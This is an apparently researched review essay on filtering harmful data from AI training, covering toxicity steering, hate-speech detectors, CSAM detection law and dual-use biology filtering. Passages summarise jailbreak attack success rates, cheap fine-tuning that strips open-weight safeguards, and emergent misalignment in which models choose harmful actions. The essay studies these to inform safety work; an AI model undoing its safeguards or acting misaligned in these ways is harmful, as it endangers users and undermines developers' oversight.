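### How far can the result be trusted?

Li and colleagues say they give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That's too strong.

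The table's comparison of steering strengths is somewhat misleading because the same strength damages the two models by different amounts. Under strong steering, the clean model's perplexity on web text rises from about 13 to 18, while the 4chan model's rises from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which leave the two with similar errors (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8. It does slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3, so its advantage on that test is limited to gentle steering. One possible reason for the difference between the tests is that the researchers used ToxiGen statements to find which heads separate toxic text from harmless text, so steering may fit ToxiGen better than other text.

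They also tested resistance to attack, using automatically generated strings meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 of the 200 requests, which could easily be chance. Some attacks might also have failed because of the 10% model's poorer writing under strong steering, not because it resisted harm.

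Models trained on more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, which could explain the benefit. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal amounts of text only for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and not for toxicity. MMLU scores stayed between 31% and 33%. Still, extra text is unlikely to be the main cause of the benefit. The model with 10% 4chan data trained on only about a tenth more text than the clean one, and the benefit shrank at higher percentages of 4chan data even though the total amount of text kept growing.

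It is harder to rule out that the result came from the kind of text rather than the abuse in it. 4chan posts are abusive, but they are also informal, argumentative and often about minorities. A model might learn to separate toxic remarks about minorities from harmless ones simply by training on more remarks about minorities. Adding the same amount of civil discussion from another forum could test this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

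Perspective alone scored the models' output. It overestimated the toxicity of the filtered models that Welbl and colleagues trained, and similar errors could make the clean model seem more toxic than it is. Perspective could also miss veiled hostility from a steered model that no longer uses obvious insults. Human raters would have helped catch both kinds of error.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny artificial model. In the larger models, they measured how accurately a classifier could detect toxicity, but higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts. Medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, the opposite of what we would expect if its toxicity direction were less entangled. This may be because the same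 steering setting moved the 4chan model's activations further, but the study doesn't establish whether that is the reason.

Finally, commercial models train on far more text. The 10% model trained on about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that was only 0.1% toxic after filtering would still contain 10 billion toxic tokens. Large developers could therefore filter heavily and still have enough toxic text if a model needs a certain amount to form a clear concept of toxicity, but not if it needs a certain share. The experiment doesn't show which it needs, because the share and the amount rose together.

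The "clean" model's training data also contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of C4 as toxic, so the study compares a little toxic text with a lot. For a developer deciding whether to filter an ordinary web crawl, with perhaps 2% to 4% toxic pages, the step from 0% to 5% is the most relevant. Preference training benefited there too, but less than in the headline comparison.

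### A larger test, with text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication at a larger scale, though they studied text about misbehaving AI systems rather than abusive language. Besides filtering out text about AI, they tried adding synthetic documents in which an AI system chooses a harmful action. In one model, these documents made up about 1% of the text throughout base-model training. Two others received a tenth as much, one during midtraining and the other in a short extra stage at the very end. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often each chose the bad action on the main set of questions.

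| Text about misbehaving AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Natural amount | 45% | 35% |
| Natural amount plus 1% throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Extra documents at the very end | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, the model with bad examples throughout was worse than the unfiltered and filtered models, but afterwards it was better than both. Li and colleagues reported the same pattern for toxicity, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may be responsible. The result also held on questions for which the researchers had written no synthetic documents, where the model chose the bad action 19% of the time, compared with 25% for the filtered model and 29% for the unfiltered one.

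The other rows are harder to explain by exposure alone. Filtering also helped a little, so models did better with either less or more of this text than the web naturally contains. Timing also mattered a great deal, since the models that got bad examples late had far fewer of them but were still much worse after post-training. If harmful text helps at all, it probably has to come early, with plenty of other training afterwards.

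These results call for caution because each row represents a single training run and the questions offered only two possible answers. The model with bad examples throughout also improved sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, while still receiving the same proportion of bad examples, and Tice and colleagues couldn't explain why. Documents about AI systems behaving well worked much better than documents about them behaving badly. A model trained with about 1% good-behaviour documents throughout chose the bad action only 13% of the time after post-training.

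### Results that favour removal

Some newer experiments found that reducing exposure works well. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and made them slightly worse at other tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias to the same extent. This comparison, which the 4chan study lacked, shows that the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias. But Li and colleagues also found that toxic text makes a base model worse. They disagree with supporters of filtering about what happens after post-training, which the reported BabyLM comparison doesn't address because it concerns pretraining.

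*IF-GUIDE* (2025) is a more direct challenge. Its method estimates which tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. Toxicity was up to ten times lower than in uncensored models and up to three times lower than with standard methods such as DPO. These are best cases, but they suggest that developers can reduce toxicity a lot by limiting what a model learns from toxic text. To compare this approach directly with adding toxic text, researchers would have to start from the same corpus and give both models the same post-training.

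Evidence from image generators is mixed. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models produced more unsafe images as the unsafe share of their training data rose, and that filtering barely affected image quality. But models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones, and later fine-tuning on only safe images made every model's output less safe. Language models may differ from image generators, because they can use their concept of toxicity to follow an instruction such as "be respectful".

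Some kinds of good behaviour also don't seem to require exposure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and found that developers could still train the models to behave as intended when asked about medicine. But that experiment filtered out knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure helps only with propensities such as toxicity.

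*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) also offers weak evidence against the idea that common concepts are easier to control. It tried to steer a model towards nine concepts. Steering had a strong effect for religion and money, a weak effect for law, and no reliable effect for the other six, including medicine and food. How often a concept's words appeared in a large body of text didn't predict the result. But the researchers used a different steering technique from Li and colleagues, changing which parts of the network processed each token, and they didn't train new models with more or less text about each concept.

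### When narrow harmful training spreads

A well-known finding called emergent misalignment seems to contradict the case for exposure altogether. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of its data, and that doesn't merely reflect a loss of ability. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was fine-tuned on wrong advice in a single field, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards.

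Adding billions of tokens from 4chan to pretraining may not have the same effect as fine-tuning on a small set of bad advice, because the two kinds of training reward different behaviour. In pretraining, the model has to predict abusive posts, recipes and court rulings side by side. Becoming more abusive in general would make it worse at predicting the recipes, so it does better by learning when to expect abuse. In narrow fine-tuning, nearly every example is a bad answer from the assistant. The model can then reduce its error by treating the assistant as a bad character, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so in every context.

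*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers found a direction inside a model that corresponds to a toxic persona. They pushed the model along this direction, without fine-tuning it, and measured how well it predicted various sets of advice. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. So a model that has to predict only bad advice can improve by adopting the toxic persona, but if it also has to predict good advice, the persona would usually make those predictions worse.

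How developers present the bad examples also matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training on rude but persuasive replies from a Reddit debating forum did less harm when the training prompt explicitly asked for a mean or harassing reply. The model could then connect the rudeness to the request instead of treating it as the assistant's normal behaviour. But the wording was important, and a prompt that asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" didn't work.

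Misbehaviour can even spread from training examples that contain nothing harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their own context, then tested them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On questions of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The rate also rose for privacy, but by less. A filter that checked each example for harm would have kept all of these training examples. The spread therefore depends partly on how models generalise from narrow data, and is not simply evidence that harmful text contaminates a model.

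Pretraining on harmful text doesn't so far seem to protect models against this kind of fine-tuning, though the case for exposure would be stronger if it did. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrow harmful data, and none of the pretraining mixes prevented the misbehaviour from spreading. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data of small models trained on artificial tasks. On the easiest task, this made little difference to how far misbehaviour spread after fine-tuning. On the hardest, raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from about 7% to 15%. Those shares are far higher than anything on the web, and repeating the test with natural language would mean training many large models from scratch. But the result raises the possibility that exposure makes a model both easier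 to correct and easier to corrupt. That would matter most for models that developers release for anyone to download and fine-tune.

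## Who needs to see the harmful material: the main model, a separate detector or people?

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text are better at recognising it, but the model that recognises toxic text doesn't have to be the one that answers users' questions. A developer could keep racist posts, for example, out of the main model's training data and use them to train a second model that only detects racism.

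Training a separate detector on harmful text wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants the main model to see it. Li and colleagues argue that training on toxic text makes a model's own output easier to correct, and training a different model can't help with that. A main model that knows little about racism might also help a user write a subtly racist speech, although a guardrail could block some of these requests. But a developer who only wants to keep the ability to detect harm doesn't have to leave harmful text in the main training data.

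### Four ways to detect harm

| Method | Accuracy | New cases | Cost | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Fair, but it may not share the developer's definition | Handles many | No second model to build, but expensive to run on a whole corpus | Highest, since every user has access to a model trained on the material |
| Separate classifier trained on restricted data | Best on text like its training examples | Weaker on unfamiliar text | Cheap to run, but needs labelled examples | Limited to whoever has the data or the classifier |
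| Database of known items | Very few false alarms | Misses them | Very cheap | Low, since companies can share fingerprints instead of the items |
| Written definition given to a general model | Depends on the wording and on what the model already knows | Good, since anyone can rewrite the definition | Expensive for each document | No new data to leak |

A written definition of harm is the most flexible option because people can change it after training, but some model must first learn enough about harmful material to apply it. A definition of antisemitism, for example, is of little use to a model that can't recognise an antisemitic code word.

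### HateBERT, an early specialist

BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018. It learned to fill in missing words, mostly in Wikipedia articles and books. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) trained BERT further on about 1.5 million posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The posts contained 43 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the 4chan text that Li and colleagues gave their 10% model. Training took 18 days on a single graphics processor.

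Only about 17% of the posts contained a word from the researchers' list of strongly offensive terms. Many of the others were probably harmless, but some must have been abuse that a word list would miss. The training clearly changed the model. When both models completed the sentence "Women are …", BERT's top three suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults.

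The researchers then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and over five training runs.

| Labelled tweets | BERT | HateBERT | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AbusEval (abuse aimed at someone) | 72.7 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| HatEval (hate against women and migrants) | 48.0 | 51.6 | 65.1 |

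The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The other two gains are about four points each, but HateBERT was still far behind the best system on HatEval. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how people write on social media, since BERT had trained on much more formal text. The study didn't include a version of BERT trained on ordinary Reddit posts, which would have shown how much the abuse itself contributed.

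HateBERT's advantage over BERT also depended on which definition it had learned. After fine-tuning on AbusEval, it did slightly better than BERT on the other two datasets. After fine-tuning on HatEval, which counts only hate against women and migrants, it scored about three points below BERT on both of the others. Caselli and colleagues attribute results like these to how compatible the datasets' definitions are.

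A specialized detector can also work poorly on unfamiliar text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, HateBERT and the three other filters let through 2,948 web sentences that MD-Judge classified as harmful representation or toxicity. MD-Judge was probably wrong about some of these, since the student annotators would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

HateBERT shows that a model can learn about abuse late in training and with little compute, without anyone adding abusive text to a general assistant's training data. But the researchers didn't fully contain the material, because they released both the model and the posts. They removed usernames and the names of the communities, but had no practical way to ask the posters for consent. A model that fills in missing words is at least less dangerous to release than a chatbot trained on the same posts.

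### Specialists and general models in 2026

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser made the most thorough recent comparison in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026). They combined 36 English hate-speech datasets, with about 650,000 training examples, and used them to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They then tested it on 17 tasks. Most involved classifying text, but one involved rewriting a toxic comment politely.

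| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), no fine-tuning | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, no fine-tuning | 55.3 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on every dataset except the one tested | 56.4 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned only on the dataset tested | 68.0 |
| Best published system for each task | 68.5 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on all the datasets | 70.3 |

The fully trained specialist beat GPT-5-mini, a general model from OpenAI, by 15 points. But when the researchers left the dataset they were testing on out of its training, its lead shrank to about one point. Most of its advantage therefore came from training on examples labelled by the same people, under the same rules, as the test.

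Those examples probably teach the model a particular definition of hate more than they teach it about hate in general. Annotators marked about half of the hateful tweets in HatEval as aimed at a specific target, compared with 85% or more in two similar datasets. On the HatEval tasks that include judging whether a tweet has a specific target, the specialist scored 80.0 after fine-tuning with HatEval's own examples and 29.3 after fine-tuning without them, slightly below the 33.3 it scored with no fine-tuning.

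The comparison also put GPT-5-mini at a disadvantage, because the prompts used words such as "hateful" without defining them. Many of the datasets came without guidelines, so the researchers couldn't supply any. A fair test of the written-definition option would give a stronger general model each dataset's rules. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5-mini.

The specialist isn't fully separate from general models either. It was fine-tuned from one, Qwen3, whose original training data probably contained plenty of abuse. A version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged only 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer in the required form. Fine-tuning on English also made the specialist worse at classifying hate in other languages, especially when it involved slurs.

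For blatant hate, the choice of detector matters much less. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) tested several detectors on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 93.2% accurate, and a simple method based on word frequencies was 89.7% accurate. On posts from Gab and Reddit, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.9%, compared with 91.0% for RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019. A developer scoring billions of pages might reasonably choose the cheaper tool and use the larger model only for doubtful cases.

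All these systems do worse on ordinary text, where hate is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested detectors on a representative sample of tweets, of which about 0.29% were hateful. Neither the specialised classifiers nor GPT-5.1 combined high precision with high recall in any language. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted hate to discuss it. The specialised classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so people could find a lot of hate by reading a small share of the tweets.

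### Child sexual abuse material

A developer can decide who sees hate speech, but the law largely determines who can see child sexual abuse material, because possessing the images is an offence. In the UK, the main exceptions are the police and a few other bodies. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) describes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, as one of the few organisations licensed to search for such material.

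Companies can still search for known images without holding a collection of them, because hash-matching requires only the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images can compute the hashes and share them. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so companies also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits an image.

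British police keep a database of this kind with millions of files. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The software alerts the officer to a match without displaying the image. But it can't find images that aren't in the database, such as new ones.

LAION-5B is a public dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, before David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* in December 2023. The paper reported more than 3,200 suspected child sexual abuse images in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

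Thiel started with links that LAION's classifier had scored as likely to be unsafe, and had the images checked with PhotoDNA. He then searched for images similar to the matches and found candidates that the hash lists had missed. The true number was probably higher, since he checked only part of the dataset. LAION withdrew LAION-5B, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection organisations.

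The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the images in LAION-5B. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand would raise nearly six million false alarms on that dataset while looking for a few thousand abuse images. Matching against known images raises very few false alarms, so it makes sense to start there and use classifiers to search for the rest.

Lists also go out of date faster now that offenders can generate new images. The IWF counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. In a later call for EU action, it reported finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

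Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, is turning to both kinds of tool. It is extending hash-matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms would also have to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, though only in content that users share publicly. These rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

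Detecting new images reliably probably requires a classifier trained on real ones or tested against them. An organisation that already holds the material lawfully could train the classifier and let AI developers use it without giving them the images. The main model does not need to be trained on the images.

### Testing models under UK law

An image generator may still be able to produce abuse images after they are removed from its training data, as *No Safe Dose* showed for unsafe images in general. Developers therefore need to test what their models can produce. But as the IWF points out, a tester who accidentally creates an illegal image could be committing an offence.

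In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to fix this. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says ministers would authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run tests. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

The plan is now law. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create defences for authorised testers. A developer would have no defence under the section until those regulations are made and the developer is authorised. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make it a crime to break them. The defences can also cover related offences, such as possessing extreme pornography or sharing intimate images of adults.

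PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also plans to bring together experts in AI and child safety to oversee the work. The experts would guard against leaks and support researchers upset by the testing.

The Act defines testing narrowly. It covers investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and checking whether the technology can be used to create it. A developer who wanted to collect abuse images to train a model, or even a detector, would probably not qualify. UK law therefore seems to let authorised people examine what a model produces without giving developers a general right to hold the material for training.

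The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. There are defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for Ofcom and the intelligence services. Ministers had not brought the offence into force by August 2026. According to the factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

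### The people who label the material

A separate detector may spare the main model from harmful text, but people usually have to read the text to label it. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and other harm. OpenAI wanted the labels for a toxicity detector, which could also help filter future training data. One worker described recurring visions after reading a passage about a child.

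Evidence also comes from larger groups, mostly of social media moderators. Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), and more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress and symptoms of secondary trauma were greater among those who saw distressing content more often. Supportive colleagues and feedback about the importance of the work seemed to help. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the content caused the distress, but the link with how often moderators saw it makes this more likely.

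For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health, including depression and post-traumatic stress. We can't tell from these interviews how common such harm is among annotators in general, but they suggest that it isn't limited to one contractor or country.

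Software can reduce how much reviewers read without necessarily reducing how much harmful text they see. At the rates from the Twitter study, a million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones. To find half of those, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 tweets without a ranking, but only about 32,000 if a classifier ranked them first. They would read 1,450 hateful tweets either way. Because the ranking spares them harmless tweets, the share of hateful ones in what they read rises from one in 345 to one in 22. Employers would have to shorten shifts or rotate staff to stop each hour of work from becoming more distressing.

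People see less of the harmful material when developers let software make the final decision. The Twitter study argues against fully automated moderation, because it would leave a lot of hate online and remove a lot of legitimate speech. Mistakes matter less when developers filter training data, since a page they wrongly delete from a corpus is still on the web. A developer might therefore accept more errors to spare people the work, provided the errors don't fall mainly on one group's writing.

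A language model can also label a detector's training data, as when Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label pages for HarmFormer. This spares people a lot of unpleasant reading, but GPT-4o had to interpret the instructions in doubtful cases, and HarmFormer learned those interpretations.

Anyone using HarmFormer can compare its results with the written instructions. Whose definition of harm applies is less clear when a developer takes labels from an existing guardrail. A corpus labelled by Llama Guard would partly follow Meta's usage policy, even if the developer who filtered it had never read the policy.

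Human labels can also hide such choices. When Edman and colleagues merged their datasets, they found 75 texts labelled hateful or offensive in one dataset and harmless in another, and kept the harmful label for all of them. These texts were a tiny fraction of the data, but a developer using the finished detector couldn't tell from its output that the annotators had disagreed.

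## When does removing material work better than keeping it?

The experiments that favour keeping harmful text in training data are mostly about toxicity. Li and colleagues, for example, found that training on 4chan posts made a model easier to detoxify. The strongest results for removal are about dangerous knowledge, especially biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People who have the parameters can run the model without safeguards or train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the copies back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. If an open-weight model never learned the dangerous material, people who remove its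 safeguards can get less dangerous help from it.

### Removing dual-use biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying the filter. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same for the main part, but in the final phase a classifier checked the documents the blocklist had caught and kept about half of them. The filtered models trained on some of their text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The classifier increased the amount of computation by less than 1%.

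The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50%. They therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first dropped every question that other language models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

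The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

The main advantage of filtering was its durability. Other safeguards for open-weight models usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, and the models' knowledge of dual-use biology stayed low. Even harmless further training, on Wikipedia articles, quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models'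 scores on dual-use biology. Many organisations adapt open-weight models to their own documents, and they could undo a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards resisted both further training and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right text for the model could also read it themselves.

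They also tried to improve on removal by adding false information about the removed subjects. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous sentence also throws away the harmless text around it. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried a finer filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve. A classifier scored every token in the corpus. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. An article about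 indoor farming that mentions food poisoning would then lose only a few words.

The token filter hurt performance in biology less than a document filter that made the model equally bad at medicine. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing when the placeholder method was used, and about one-thirtieth when documents were filtered. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, the token-filtered ones did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects.

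A developer would still want such a model to refuse medical questions instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

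This seems to contradict the evidence that models need exposure to toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that the text is unfamiliar. Insults consist mostly of familiar words, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of toxicity. In line with this explanation, the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore find it hard to make such a model refuse questions about one removed subject while helping with another.

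Filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When researchers deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier if the model being trained is large enough, but it also makes that model somewhat worse at everything else.

### How hard is it to restore the knowledge?

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but it is still a small amount of training. The 305 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the text used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing. They treat a run of that length as enough to undo the filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models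 as resistant up to that point. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap, but they expect the shortage of suitable text to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to compile.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the durability of data removal on protein language models, which train on protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without data from viruses. The larger models trained without that data were worse at tasks involving viruses and about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance for about $80 at most. The researchers already had the removed data, so their result is little evidence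 about cases where the data is hard to find, though proteins in public databases would be easy to find.

Developers can also combine filtering with training against some of the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from a corpus and then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

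| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, which here means disrupting the model's representation of medical text after pretraining, added little. Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did.

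The first column is less encouraging. One of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after 305 million. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and removed a much broader subject. The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary. It is therefore hard to judge a claim that filtering is durable without knowing what the test measured.

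### Is knowledge different from behaviour?

O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about knowledge and propensities would explain why removal seems to work for weapons-related biology but not for toxicity. A model can't guess the details of a laboratory procedure, so if only a few documents contain them, deleting those documents prevents the model from learning them. But a model that has learned ordinary English already has nearly everything it needs to insult someone. The same is true of other propensities, such as complying with harmful requests. For propensities, O'Brien and colleagues think Li and colleagues may be right that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

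They came up with the hypothesis to reconcile their own results with the results on toxicity, so those results can't also confirm it. They ran one further check, on models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general. As the hypothesis would predict, the filtered models weren't consistently harder to corrupt through further training than the unfiltered ones.

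Later experiments partly support the claim about knowledge. Filtering made models much worse at medicine, which is a matter of knowledge, though not of rare knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all the tokens in their corpus. Filtering may therefore work on common subjects too, if a developer is willing to delete that much. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. (This isn't a fully independent judgement, because Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*, was among the report's writers.)

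The evidence for the claim about propensities is weaker. Welbl and colleagues reduced toxic output by filtering, and Tice and colleagues' models chose the bad action slightly less often after post-training if their data had contained no text about AI. So removal can change behaviour, but the change may not last when somebody tries to reverse it, which is O'Brien and colleagues' main concern. None of these studies tested the claim directly by removing some knowledge and some toxic text from the same corpus, then trying equally hard to restore both.

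### Image generators trained without unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on image datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. Each trained version then generated 10,000 images, and a classifier counted the unsafe ones.

| Training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe training images | Generated images that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
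| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Nine in ten of the prompts were attempts to get an unsafe image. On the ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so people who weren't looking for them would not have noticed a difference between the models.

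The models in the second and last rows trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model in the last row trained on far fewer safe ones and produced clearly more unsafe output. With a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe images therefore mattered more than their number. The 4chan experiment couldn't separate these two effects. We can't assume that language models behave the same way, but if they do, a developer with a huge corpus couldn't count on a small share of toxic text having a large effect just because it amounts to a lot of text.

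The model in the first row had a rate of 16.6% even though it had trained on no images that the filter considered unsafe. In case the filter had missed some, the researchers trained another model only on images that passed four separate classifiers, and its rate was still 13.6%. The training images were AI-generated, but switching to real images from the web, filtered in the same way, raised the rate to 23.1%. The researchers think the model assembles unsafe images out of safe parts. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one designed to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate more than stricter filtering did, to 9.6%.

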